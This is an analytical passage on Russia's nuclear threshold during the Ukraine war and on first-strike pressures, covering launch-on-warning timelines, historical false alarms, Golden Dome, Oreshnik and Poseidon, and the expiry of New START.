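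Kristin Ven Bruusgaard, a Norwegian specialist on Russian strategy, links the changes to the conventional balance. She expects Russia to rely on nuclear threats when its conventional forces are weak, and less so as those forces improve. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Russian General Staff modelled a conventional campaign that destroyed a quarter of Russia's strategic forces in the Far East in three days. NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 made such a campaign look realistic, and Russia's 2000 doctrine set a low threshold for nuclear use. Russia then acquired precise missiles and better air defences, which gave it other ways to respond, and it raised the threshold in 2010.

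Bruusgaard also thinks Western analysts have confused different kinds of war. Russian strategists discussed limited nuclear strikes for a regional war in which a stronger enemy attacked Russia, not for small wars with limited aims. In her view, such a strike would show that Moscow was willing to risk further escalation rather than confident of avoiding it.

If she is right, heavy conventional losses in Ukraine should have made Russia rely more on nuclear weapons. To some extent they did. *Ukraine war drives shift in Russian nuclear thinking* (BusinessLIVE, 2024) reports that the International Institute for Strategic Studies found the war had reduced Moscow's confidence in its conventional forces and made its shorter-range nuclear weapons more important. Russia also lowered its declared nuclear threshold in 2024. The timing fits less well. Russia's army was in its worst position in autumn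 2022, yet *Moscow Does Not Believe in Tears* (Fink, Rosa-Hernandez and Overfield, 2024) found that most Russian officials, including Putin, continued to reject a lower threshold.

### February 2022: the alert order

When Putin announced the invasion on 24 February 2022, he warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history. Three days later he ordered Russia's strategic nuclear forces onto higher alert.

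Russia's doctrine at the time gave no grounds for using nuclear weapons, since nobody had attacked Russia. The order also seems to have changed little in practice. The defence minister reported that extra staff had joined the duty shifts at nuclear command posts. According to Real Clear Defense (2026), US officials saw no change in Russia's nuclear posture after this or later threats. Podvig thinks Putin was asserting that nuclear weapons gave Russia special rights, whether or not he feared that NATO would intervene. We can learn something from the episode about how Russia uses nuclear threats, but almost nothing about its threshold.

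### Autumn 2022: retreat from annexed land

In September 2022 Ukrainian troops broke through in the Kharkiv region and Russian units fled. Putin called up reservists and said he was not bluffing about using every means to defend Russia. On 30 September he annexed four Ukrainian regions, none of which his army fully controlled. In October, Russian officials claimed that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. Western governments feared that Moscow was creating a pretext for escalation.

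Podvig interprets Russia's annexation of Ukrainian regions as an attempt to present their loss as a threat to the state's very existence. The 2020 doctrine required such a threat before a nuclear response to a conventional attack. He was fairly calm even at the time, though he qualified the title of his 2022 article, *A Russian Nuclear Strike on Ukraine Is Not a Threat*, with "At Least Not Yet."

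Outsiders know little about Russian deliberations in these weeks, but more than they know about those at any other point in the war. In November 2022 the New York Times reported, citing American officials, that senior Russian officers had discussed when and how they might use a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine. Putin had not taken part, and the Americans saw no sign that Russia was moving warheads into place. *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* recalls that William Burns, then director of the CIA, later described the danger that autumn as a "genuine risk". Podvig says that no outsider knows for certain whether Russia was considering nuclear use. The American accounts and Podvig could both be right, because officers may study an option that their president never takes up.

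On 11 November Russia completed its withdrawal from the city of Kherson, the only regional capital it had captured since the invasion. Six weeks earlier, Putin had declared the city's people Russian citizens for ever. Russia's withdrawal without using nuclear weapons is the best evidence we have that annexing a place does not put it under nuclear protection. But the retreat was orderly, and most of the troops escaped across the Dnipro river. American officials had worried more about a rout that would trap thousands of Russian soldiers or open the road to Crimea, and that did not happen.

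### 2024: early-warning radars and the Kursk region

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked two of the radar stations that warn Russia of incoming missiles, one at Armavir in the south and one near Orsk, close to Kazakhstan. They damaged at least the first. Russia's 2020 doctrine already listed attacks on critical sites that would disrupt a nuclear response among its conditions for using nuclear weapons. A warning radar is arguably such a site, because Russia cannot launch on warning without one. But losing one station would not have left Russia without warning of an attack, because it has other radars and satellites.

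Washington told Kyiv that it was concerned. Russia did not retaliate with nuclear weapons. It was holding an exercise with nonstrategic nuclear forces that month, but had announced it more than two weeks before the first radar attack, so it was not a response.

Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region on 6 August 2024 and took roughly 1,000 square kilometres, the first foreign occupation of Russian territory since the Second World War. The incursion did not come close to threatening the state's existence, so the 2020 doctrine did not allow a nuclear response. Under the present doctrine, which Putin signed that November, a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity is enough. Ukraine still held part of the region then and kept some of it until the following spring. Russia fought back with conventional forces and North Korean infantry.

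Kursk is a better test of the new wording than the annexed regions are, because nobody disputes that it belongs to Russia. Moscow evidently did not consider the loss of a small border area critical, even for months. But the area was less than 0.01% of Russia's territory, so the episode does not show how Russia would react to losing a large city or Kaliningrad.

Minic describes how Moscow began in 2023 to back its words with actions to make its threats more believable. This ended with the launch in November 2024 of the Oreshnik, a missile that can carry nuclear warheads but had none when it hit the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Russia fired it days after Ukraine first used longer-range American and British missiles against targets in Russia. Moscow could therefore send a dramatic nuclear signal without a nuclear explosion.

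### June 2025: drones at the bomber bases

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched more than a hundred small drones from lorries parked near air bases deep inside Russia, including one in Siberia. The drones destroyed or damaged several of the bombers that carry Russia's nuclear cruise missiles.

The attack arguably met the same condition as the radar strikes, now paragraph 19(c) of the 2024 doctrine, because the bombers are part of Russia's nuclear response. But Moscow could reasonably disagree, since most of the bomber fleet survived, Russia's silos and submarines were untouched, and it could still have retaliated on a huge scale.

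Paragraph 19(e), on massed launches of aircraft and drones, applies only if they cross the Russian border, and these drones took off inside Russia. The same condition limits how far this attack fits Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Eyeball to eyeball* (2024), which had interpreted the new doctrine as technically allowing a nuclear response to a drone attack.

Russian negotiators met a Ukrainian delegation in Istanbul the next day, as planned. Putin told Donald Trump by phone that Russia would have to respond, and Russia then hit Kyiv and other cities with a large conventional attack. There is no reliable account of whether anyone in the Kremlin proposed a nuclear response.

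The attack may still have made nuclear use somewhat more likely in the long run. *Reading Russia's Nuclear Threats* (Stulberg, 2026) suggests that the cumulative damage from many small strikes on strategic forces could make a preventive nuclear attack seem worth the risk. Moscow might therefore not tolerate repeated raids, even though it tolerated this one.

### What Putin and Medvedev said in 2026

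In February 2026, a Russian intelligence service accused France and Britain of considering giving Ukraine nuclear weapons. All three countries denied it, and *Russia Concocts Fresh Ukrainian Bomb Claims* (Arms Control Association, 2026) compares the accusation to the dirty bomb claims of 2022. Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, said that if Ukraine received such weapons, Russia would have to use any means necessary against targets in Ukraine, "including non-strategic nuclear weapons" (*Medvedev threatens nuclear strikes against Ukraine, UK, France*, Kyiv Independent). *The Bear With The Bomb* (Loss and Westgaard, 2026) reports that Russia moved some of its warheads to Belarus in May.

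Putin was vaguer in his Valdai speech on 1 October. The Moscow Times reports that he warned that the moment when nothing can be changed may come "very quickly and unexpectedly for everyone", but he named no action that would bring it about. Brookings' *Why Putin is again rattling the nuclear saber* (2026) concludes that he doesn't want a nuclear war and raises the threat to bully others.

In an article for the Moscow Journal of International Law on 23 November, Medvedev gave an unusually direct explanation of Russia's restraint. He wrote that events in Ukraine had not yet created a "direct necessity" to use nuclear weapons. According to Pronedra, he added that the president considers the damage actually done and whether a response would be proportionate. Kommersant reports that he also claimed Russia never decided to use nuclear weapons in the war, because it had no need to. Officials may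 still have considered it.

Medvedev also claimed that Ukraine and the West had already created "situations" in which the doctrine allowed nuclear use, according to an account of the article by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, on Vlasti.net. If he is right, at least one of the published conditions has been met without a nuclear response, so the conditions permit nuclear use but don't require it. An adversary therefore can't be sure whether meeting a condition will bring a strike, even if Russia held back when the same condition was met before.

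The article is less reassuring about pre-emption. Medvedev wrote that Russia could strike first if a Western country gave Ukraine a nuclear weapon, openly or secretly. Vesti quotes him as saying that the doctrine in effect permits a preventive strike if the state's existence is at stake or Russia has suffered "unacceptable damage". Paragraph 19 of the 2024 text contains neither phrase, and Putin said in 2018 that Russia's doctrine did not provide for a preventive strike. Medvedev does not decide on nuclear use, and ISW regards his threats as part of a Kremlin campaign to make the West restrain Ukraine. His article is therefore better evidence of what Moscow wants others to fear than of when it would use nuclear weapons.

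### Bluff, successful pressure or restraint

The same events have led observers to three different conclusions.

| Reading | What supports it | What it does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| The threats were bluff | Russia made well over a hundred threats and carried out none | Why American officials with access to intelligence took the danger seriously in 2022 |
| The threats worked by limiting Western aid | NATO stayed out of the war, and its members delayed some weapons for months or years | Why the aid continued and grew more powerful |
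| Doctrine and foreign pressure restrained Russia | Russian officials fell back on their strict doctrine when other governments objected | Whether Russia was ever desperate enough for these limits to matter |

These conclusions partly answer different questions, so more than one can be true. For example, a bluff can work if the other side believes it.

Counting Russia's nuclear threats does little to show whether they were bluffs. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, wants governments to separate threats serious enough to require a response from vague allusions meant to stir up anxiety. Re: Russia (2024) makes a similar distinction between Putin's own statements at moments of crisis and the steady background talk of officials such as Medvedev, which in its assessment is aimed more at Russians. Many of the threats were also conditional, for example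 on a danger to the state's survival, and the fact that Russia has not used nuclear weapons does not show that such a threat was a bluff if its condition was never met.

The evidence that Russia's nuclear threats affected Western policy is stronger, but easy to exaggerate. *The Effectiveness of Russian Nuclear Signaling in the Ukraine War* (Reif, 2026) identifies three aims of the threats: keeping the West from intervening, limiting its support for Kyiv and making Ukraine capitulate. Ukraine has not capitulated. According to a 2025 study by CNA, an American research organisation, the threats deterred direct intervention but did not stop the flow of arms.

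It is uncertain whether Russia's nuclear threats deterred even intervention. In December 2021, before the invasion, Joe Biden had already ruled out sending American troops to defend Ukraine. Chyba, in *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review*, points out that Ukraine was not a NATO member, so no treaty obliged the alliance to fight for it. Russia's arsenal surely influenced Biden's decision, but it would have done so without any speeches, so the threats may have added little.

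The effect on arms supplies is easier to see. Idarand (2025) argues in *For as Long as It Works* that Western governments set red lines for themselves and that their caution harmed Ukraine. They hesitated over tanks, fighter aircraft and longer-range missiles, then supplied many of them. Low stocks and political disputes contributed to the delays, as did fear of escalation. Lambert-Deslandes (2024) argues in *Careful Responses* that NATO governments neglected to reassure their own citizens, so threats of doubtful credibility caused media frenzies.

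Many Russians were disappointed by the results of their country's nuclear signalling. Fink and colleagues found that officials, military analysts and civilian experts generally agreed that it had not achieved all its goals. In September 2026 the newspaper Kommersant was still asking Western experts why their countries did not fear Russian nuclear weapons.

Podvig's explanation is the most hopeful. He argues that foreign objections to the early threats led Russian officials to return to their own strict doctrine. In June 2022 the members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons condemned all nuclear threats. At the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference that August, Russia had to stress that only an existential threat could justify nuclear use. Chinese, Indian and German leaders spoke out in the autumn, and in November the G20 summit in Bali declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible".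 Russia also stated officially that its doctrine did not allow "expansive interpretation".

Chinese and Indian objections probably mattered most, because Russia depended on trade with both countries and had little left to lose in its relations with the West. Podvig adds that even Karaganov acknowledged in 2024 that Russia would have to explain itself to friendly countries before using a nuclear weapon. Russia's revision of its doctrine also gives Podvig's argument some support, since a government has less reason to rewrite a document that does not constrain it.

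But the revision also shows that the constraint is weak, because Putin could change the document whenever he liked. Foreign pressure peaked in November 2022, when the front was stabilising and Russia's military need to use nuclear weapons was falling. Fear of an American conventional response, doubt that a nuclear strike would help on the battlefield and foreign disapproval would all have pushed Putin towards restraint. Podvig shows convincingly that the pressure changed what Russian officials said, but he has much less evidence that it changed what they would have done, and too little to support his conclusion that nuclear weapons are "essentially unusable".

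### Why one war cannot fix the threshold

Each episode in which Russia held back shows that the pressure was not enough to make it use nuclear weapons, but not how much more would have been. Suppose three possibilities are equally likely at the start:

- Russia has a low threshold, with a one-in-two chance of using nuclear weapons in each of four tests: the retreat from Kherson, the radar strikes, Kursk and the bomber raid.
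- It would use them only if its army collapsed or it was about to lose Crimea.
- It would never use them over Ukraine.

After four tests without nuclear use, the chance that the threshold is low falls from 33 percent to 3. The other two possibilities rise to about 48 percent each, because the evidence fits both equally well. The numbers are invented, and the tests were not fully independent, since the same president made every decision. Still, the war has made a very low threshold much less believable, though we don't know what would happen in a Russian defeat. Non-use also doesn't show that the danger was small, because even if the chance of nuclear use in autumn 2022 was one in five, non-use was still the most likely outcome.

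Shapiro (2026), in *The Paradox of Victory*, argues that Russia has not been close to defeat since autumn 2022 and so has had no reason to reconsider nuclear use. He thinks leaders would consider it only if they believed that they were losing and that defeat would endanger their rule and safety. He would expect the danger to return if Ukraine were about to retake the east and Crimea, though the slow-moving front makes this a more distant prospect than in 2022.

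Andreas Umland and Mariana Budjeryn argue in the Polish magazine Nowa Europa Wschodnia that a nuclear strike could do Moscow more harm than good. A Ukrainian version of the essay on ZAXID.NET lists nuclear powers that lost wars without using their weapons, including France in Algeria, the United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Algeria is the closest parallel, because France treated it as part of its territory. But none of these defeats brought a hostile army to the loser's border, and Charles de Gaulle chose to leave Algeria. Putin might find it harder to survive the loss of Crimea. The precedents suggest that nuclear use in defeat is less likely than many people assume, but they don't rule it out.

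Russia's restraint towards Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, is weak evidence of how it would behave in a war with NATO. NATO's conventional forces could threaten Russia's army, government and nuclear forces at once, so such a war would be much closer to the regional war that Russian theorists had in mind when they wrote about limited strikes. Russia might be more cautious because NATO could retaliate with nuclear weapons, or less cautious because it would have more to lose.

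Records of what Putin, his ministers and the General Staff discussed between September and November 2022 would reduce the uncertainty most, but they may stay closed for decades. They might show whether anyone proposed a nuclear strike, what setback would have justified it, and whether Putin refused because of American warnings, Chinese objections or the lack of a useful target.

In the meantime, exercises and warhead movements are the best substitute evidence of Russia's threshold. Between 2004 and 2010, Russian forces practised nuclear use at the end of a conventional war. If they now practise it early in one, that would suggest a lower threshold. Russian theorists proposed several steps before a limited strike, including raising the readiness of nonstrategic forces, issuing warheads to the troops and moving nuclear-armed units to the threatened area. Russia has held exercises and sent warheads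 to Belarus, but American officials saw no warheads moving into position in 2022. If Russia took these steps in a future crisis and stopped before a strike, outsiders would learn more about its threshold than they would from more threats.

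## Whether forces and lost treaty limits create pressure to strike first

A leader whose army is losing may have days to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, but one whose officers report incoming missiles has minutes, and no pledge or published threshold gives him more time. His choice will depend largely on how much he trusts his sensors and how much of his arsenal would survive if he waited.

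### Launch on warning, minute by minute

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. The times below are rough estimates for a Russian attack on American silos.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | Infrared satellites detect the heat of the missiles' engines |
| 1–4 | Warning officers check that the sensors are working and judge whether the attack is real |
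| 4–8 | Senior commanders join an emergency call and aides find the president |
| 8–12 | Ground radars pick up the missiles, which gives a second, independent warning |
| 12–20 | The president hears the options and decides |
| 20–25 | The order goes out, crews check its codes and the silo missiles leave |
| 30 | Warheads land |

The US president has about eight minutes to decide how to respond to a warning of nuclear attack, if everyone who handles the warning before him acts quickly. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had only six minutes.

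Russia's procedure is similar, but its leaders probably have less time. A missile from an American submarine could hit Moscow in 10 to 15 minutes. *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine*, a RUSI study (Kaushal and Dolzikova, 2025), puts the flight time from eastern Germany at five minutes for a ballistic or hypersonic missile. For much of 2015, Russia also had no working early-warning satellites, so the first alert would have come from radar.

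Nobody can complete the steps in the table in five minutes. A government that faces such missiles can accept having to absorb the attack, delegate the decision in advance, or plan to destroy the launchers before they fire. The Soviet Union built a partial solution, a system called Perimeter. If sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership was lost, a crew in a deep bunker could order the retaliation. A leader who trusts this system has less need to act on a doubtful warning.

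Launch on warning also saves less than people tend to assume. The United States keeps 400 of its 1,770 deployed warheads in silos, so if it waited out an attack before launching, it would lose at most 23 percent of its deployed warheads in the silos, and its submarines at sea would be unharmed. Russia depends more on silos, but Arbatov calculates that it too could wait and still inflict unacceptable damage, at least if its forces were on alert.

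### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live system at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, and screens there showed a massive Soviet attack. Missile crews went on alert. Fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though he was not aboard. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and called off the alarm after about six minutes.

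On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and the ground radars had detected nothing. The satellite system had misidentified sunlight reflected off clouds as rocket engines.

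On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights, and it looked to a Russian radar crew like a missile from an American submarine. Norway had notified Moscow weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the crew. Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was reportedly activated before officers worked out that the rocket would land well outside Russia. Analysts disagree about how seriously anyone in Moscow took the alarm.

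Requiring a second kind of sensor to confirm an alarm is excellent protection against malfunctions. Suppose that satellites and radars each produce one serious false alarm every ten years, that each alarm lasts ten minutes, and that the failures are independent. False alarms from both would overlap about once in 2.6 million years. But the rule doesn't help when officers misread a real object, as in 1995, because both sensors would detect it correctly. It also protects less well in a war, when one of the two may have been bombed.

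Petrov's reasoning about five missiles would be less safe today. The United States now has a low-yield submarine warhead meant for limited strikes, so an attack with one or two missiles is no longer absurd. As Kaushal and Dolzikova point out, this warhead flies on the same missile as higher-yield warheads, so Russian officers would struggle to tell a small strike from the start of a big one.

All three alarms came when the two countries were not at war. In each case the officers had good reason to think an attack unlikely, so they gave the warning less weight. In a severe crisis, officers would find the same warnings more believable.

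### Could Russia lose its ability to retaliate?

In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that the United States could probably destroy Russia's entire long-range nuclear arsenal in a first strike. Their model appeared in *International Security* as "The End of MAD?", with a popular version in *Foreign Affairs*. It assumed a surprise attack on Russian forces at peacetime alert, with most submarines in port and most mobile missiles in garrison. Lieber and Press assigned several warheads to each target and used estimates of accuracy, reliability and silo strength to calculate what would survive. They found a good chance that no Russian long-range weapons would survive, even if American weapons were 20 percent less accurate, or Russian silos 50 percent harder, than they had assumed.

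Such results are very sensitive to small failures. If an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 150 targets, the chance of destroying all of them is only 22 percent. At 95 percent per target, that chance falls to about one in 2,000, and on average seven or eight targets survive. If each surviving target is a missile with four warheads, the attacker should expect about 30 warheads in reply.

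The article provoked an outcry in Russia. Yegor Gaidar, a former acting prime minister, wrote in the *Financial Times* that even Russians who were not usually anti-American had taken it for official American policy. *Foreign Affairs* later printed replies from Podvig and Arbatov, among others. The most common objection was that no president could risk American cities on a calculation that one submarine at sea would invalidate. A modern Russian missile submarine can carry 16 missiles with up to six warheads each.

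Lieber and Press also modeled Russia's forces when they were near their weakest. Russia has since built new submarines and mobile missiles, and by 2019 Arbatov estimated that an attacker could destroy at most half of its strategic forces. His estimate is for a crisis in which Russia has had some warning, so it doesn't directly contradict the 2006 model, which assumed a surprise attack during a calm period. But an American president would have the least reason to order an attack during such a period.

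Technological change has also favoured the attacker. Lieber and Press argued in 2017 that better accuracy and surveillance were making nuclear arsenals in general easier to find and destroy, and Russian officers now have a similar worry.

### What Russian officers fear

Kaushal and Dolzikova trace the recent worry to changes after 2017. A new fuze lets the most common American submarine warhead destroy silos, which previously required a larger warhead. This frees the larger warheads for other tasks, such as saturating the areas where Russia hides its mobile missiles. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019, which raised the prospect of American launchers in Europe. Their conventional missiles could hit Russian radars, air defences and missile trucks. Missile defences might then intercept whatever Russia had left to fire.

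No single part of this would disarm Russia, and Kaushal and Dolzikova call the Russian assessments "highly debatable". They also report that Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, considers the danger distant. Russian officers mostly fear that Russia could no longer be certain of retaliating successfully, which is a milder fear than disarmament.

That fear alone could change how Russia fights. A state that doubts its second strike can't safely fire one small nuclear weapon and wait, because the response might be an attack on its entire arsenal. It has to raise its alert level early and destroy the most threatening launchers quickly. Russia has too few conventional missiles, and is too poor at finding moving targets, to do this across Europe, so it would have to use many nuclear weapons. On this argument, Russia would be less likely to use nuclear weapons for coercion,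 but more likely to use many of them at once if a war with NATO went badly.

The war in Ukraine adds a practical difficulty, because missile defences would make it hard for Russia to limit the damage from a nuclear strike precisely. Ukraine's Western-supplied defences have shot down many Russian missiles, and NATO's might do the same. If defences stop 70 percent of missiles and Russia wants a 90 percent chance of at least one nuclear explosion on an air base, it must fire seven. On average two would get through, and there is about a one-in-three chance that three or more would.

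Kaushal and Dolzikova found a growing number of articles about American counterforce attacks in a decade of three Russian military journals, with a sharp rise after 2020. But they found no officer who admitted that Russia had lost flexible options, so that claim is an inference. Officers who describe a growing threat may also be asking for money. Russia's behaviour is better evidence than what its officers write. It now keeps missile submarines near the American coast for almost the whole year, which heavily strains a small fleet. An attack from there would give Washington as little warning as Moscow fears having. Some former American officials think the patrols are mainly for prestige.

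The study, which the US European Command funded, concludes that European air defences and long-range missiles can limit Russia's freedom to make nuclear threats. It also acknowledges that the same weapons make escalation harder to control once a war has begun. Because they lower the chance of nuclear coercion but worsen the outcome if deterrence fails, anyone who worries mainly about the largest wars should hesitate to support them.

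### When a conventional attack looks like the start of a nuclear one

In "Escalation through Entanglement" (2018), Acton pointed out that many warning and communication systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. American early-warning satellites, for instance, can detect the launch of conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones. An enemy in a conventional war would therefore have a reason to attack them even if it had no plan for a nuclear first strike, and Washington could mistake the attack for preparation for one.

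Acton described three ways this could lead to nuclear use. The victim might misread the attack. It might realise it was losing the sensors it needed to find and intercept enemy missiles, and decide to limit the damage while it still could. Or it might fear for its own ability to retaliate. The second applies only to states that want damage limitation, so a strictly defensive strategy would remove it, but not the other two.

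Ukraine's drone attacks on Russian warning radars in 2024 are the closest thing to a test of whether attacks on warning systems lead to escalation. Russia did not escalate, but it also had no reason to expect a nuclear attack to follow. Acton has since proposed that the major powers keep their satellites away from each other's high-altitude warning and communication satellites. They would give up little by following such a rule, and each could monitor whether the others complied.

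### Golden Dome

The American missile shield is the least developed part of the scenario Russia fears. Donald Trump ordered it in January 2025 to stop attacks from any enemy, including Russia and China. In September 2026, the general in charge, Michael Guetlein, gave a narrower priority, defending against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack". Decapitation here means a surprise attack on the country's leaders. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes a first stage that would link existing defences by 2028 and a second that would use new technology by 2035.

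The first stage doesn't threaten Russia's ability to retaliate. The United States has 44 interceptors designed to stop intercontinental missiles, enough to engage 11 warheads if it fires four at each. A shield for the leadership could add to stability, because a president who expects to survive the first minutes has less reason to rush a decision.

The second stage is more troubling, mainly because of weapons in orbit. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes space-based interceptors as satellites that ram missiles whose engines are still burning. The engines burn for only a few minutes and the satellites are always moving, so most satellites are out of reach of a given launch site at any moment. If one in 500 were within reach, 5,000 interceptors could engage ten missiles fired together. Russia could easily overwhelm that defense with an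 intact force, but not with only ten missiles left after a first strike.

This constellation does not yet exist, according to Scoles's *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (2026). Twelve contractors have passed ground tests, and flight tests begin in 2027. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system fulfilling Trump's entire order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, while Guetlein puts his programme at $185 billion over ten. Money is already a problem. The Pentagon asked for $17.1 billion in one-off funding for 2027, and Senate appropriators offered another $9.4 billion through the ordinary budget instead, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

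So Russia has little to fear from Golden Dome before the mid-2030s, and perhaps nothing after that if Congress withdraws support. But because weapons take ten or fifteen years to develop, a cautious Russian planner has to prepare now for a missile defense that may never be built.

### Oreshnik, Burevestnik and Poseidon

Russia began some of its new weapons as insurance against American missile defence. They differ greatly in what they do to a crisis.

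| Weapon | What it is | Does it secure retaliation? | Does it shorten decision time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oreshnik | A mobile intermediate-range ballistic missile, nuclear or conventional | Slightly, against Europe | Yes, for European governments |
| Burevestnik | A nuclear-powered cruise missile with a very long range | Yes, if it works | Little, though radars might see it late |
| Poseidon | A nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross an ocean | Yes, if it works | No |

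Poseidon is close to Schelling's ideal of a purely retaliatory weapon. It would take more than a day to cross the Atlantic, so it is useless for a surprise attack on missile silos, and no missile defence could stop it. Its natural targets are ports and coastal cities. In October 2025 Putin announced that Russia had tested one under nuclear power, and days later Russia launched a second submarine built to carry it.

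Burevestnik can fly around missile defences. Russia said in the same month that one had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours, after earlier failed tests. Putin said that Russia still had to prepare the infrastructure to deploy it. Because the missile flies low, it could in principle evade radar and hit a command post without warning, but it takes hours to arrive, which makes it poorly suited to an attack that must destroy hundreds of targets at once.

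Neither weapon adds much to Russia's capabilities, since it can already retaliate with hundreds of warheads. Kaushal and Dolzikova take the decision to fund the weapons as a sign that Moscow's fears are real. That seems right, because a country planning a first strike would be unlikely to spend scarce money on a slow torpedo.

Oreshnik is the main danger because it can reach European capitals in minutes, and nobody watching a launch can tell whether it carries nuclear warheads. Russia fired Oreshniks without nuclear warheads at Dnipro in 2024 and at western Ukraine in January 2026. Weeks before the second strike, it announced that the missile was on duty in Belarus. Russia thus creates for Europe the same problem it complains of facing itself. The launcher is fairly hard to destroy because it is mobile, but the missile cannot reach most of the United States and adds little to Russia's main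 deterrent.

### What the treaties limited

Four agreements dealt with the weapons that make a first strike tempting.

| Treaty | Main limits | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Two missile defence sites each, later one, with up to 100 interceptors per site | The United States left in June 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | No land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres | The United States left in August 2019, after accusing Russia of violating it |
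| START II, 1993 | No land-based missiles with several warheads; 3,000 to 3,500 warheads each | Never took effect |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed launchers each | Expired in February 2026 |

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned nationwide missile defenses, which removed one reason to build more missiles. George W. Bush withdrew from it because he wanted protection from states such as North Korea, and the few dozen interceptors the United States then deployed could not stop Russia's arsenal. But the withdrawal did lasting damage to predictability, because Russian planners no longer had any assurance about how large the defenses might become. That uncertainty helped lead Russia to develop the Burevestnik cruise missile and the Poseidon torpedo.

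START II would have done most for crisis stability because it banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads, each of which can destroy several enemy missiles, as in the silo example. Russia would have had to scrap its heavy SS-18s. The US Senate approved the treaty in 1996, and the Russian parliament approved it in 2000 on condition that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty survived. The day after the United States withdrew from that treaty, Russia declared that START II no longer bound it. The United States thus gave up the limits it most wanted on Russian missiles, and Russia gave up those it most wanted on American missile defenses.

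New START was more modest: it capped numbers but let each side put many warheads on one missile. It also counted each bomber as a single warhead, so estimates of about 1,800 deployed Russian warheads don't show that Russia broke the limit of 1,550. Its best feature was the information it gave each side about the other's forces. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year and count the warheads on a missile of its choice. The two sides also exchanged data and notified each other when they moved or converted weapons.

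New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. According to CFR's *U.S.-Russia Arms Control Treaty Set to Expire*, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023 in response to American military support for Ukraine, but said it would respect the numerical limits. Verification, which was more valuable than the limits, had ended years before the treaty expired.

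### An offer, a refusal and a promise to talk

On 22 September 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for one more year if the United States did the same, according to Arms Control Association's *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*. Trump told reporters that it sounded like a good idea. By January 2026 he was saying "If it expires, it expires" and that he wanted a better agreement that included more countries, according to Arms Control Association's *Trump on New START* (2026). The treaty ended on 5 February without a formal American answer, though Trump publicly rejected the offer that day and called for a modernised treaty instead.

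The main American objection, given in Cyprus Mail's *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits* (2026), is that the limits left too few deployed weapons to deter Russia and China together. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, thought a one-year stopgap would have helped Washington in its dealings with Beijing, according to The Pulse of NH's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*.

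Putin's offer had limited value because it came without inspections or agreed definitions. After the treaty lapsed, the news site Axios reported an informal deal to stay within the limits for six months. The deal would have expired in August. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, observed that without verification, both countries could do more or less as they liked.

Moscow also had a selfish reason to want the limits, because the United States can add warheads faster. To comply with New START, the United States disabled four missile tubes on each of its 14 ballistic missile submarines. Reopening all 56 would make room for up to 448 more warheads, at eight per missile. The Minuteman missiles in American silos originally carried three warheads each and now carry one. Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, blamed the end of the treaty on Washington's wish to use this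 spare capacity, according to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026). His complaint is self-serving but has some basis, since Congress has already funded work on the tubes.

In a crisis, extra warheads on Minuteman missiles would be more dangerous than extra warheads on submarines. Warheads on submarines at sea are hard to destroy, so they don't invite attack, although their accuracy would add to Russia's fears about its silos. If Russia fired two warheads at each Minuteman silo, with the 0.8 kill chance used earlier, it would now use two warheads to destroy, on average, fewer than one. If each missile carried three, the same two warheads would destroy nearly three, and Russia would begin to gain by striking first.

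Nobody outside the two governments can say with confidence whether a build-up has begun. Lewis expects some submarines to go to sea with more warheads without Russia knowing. The missiles have changed little since January, but each side now has to guess how many warheads the other is loading, and military planners rarely underestimate. This uncertainty is probably the most important effect of the treaty's end so far.

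Talks have hardly started. Kommersant reported in August that Washington had refused a dialogue under current conditions. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 16 November the American ambassador to NATO, Matthew Whitaker, said a new treaty including all the nuclear powers was possible, according to RIA Novosti. The Shenzhen declaration followed three days later and included a promise of a dialogue on nuclear risks.

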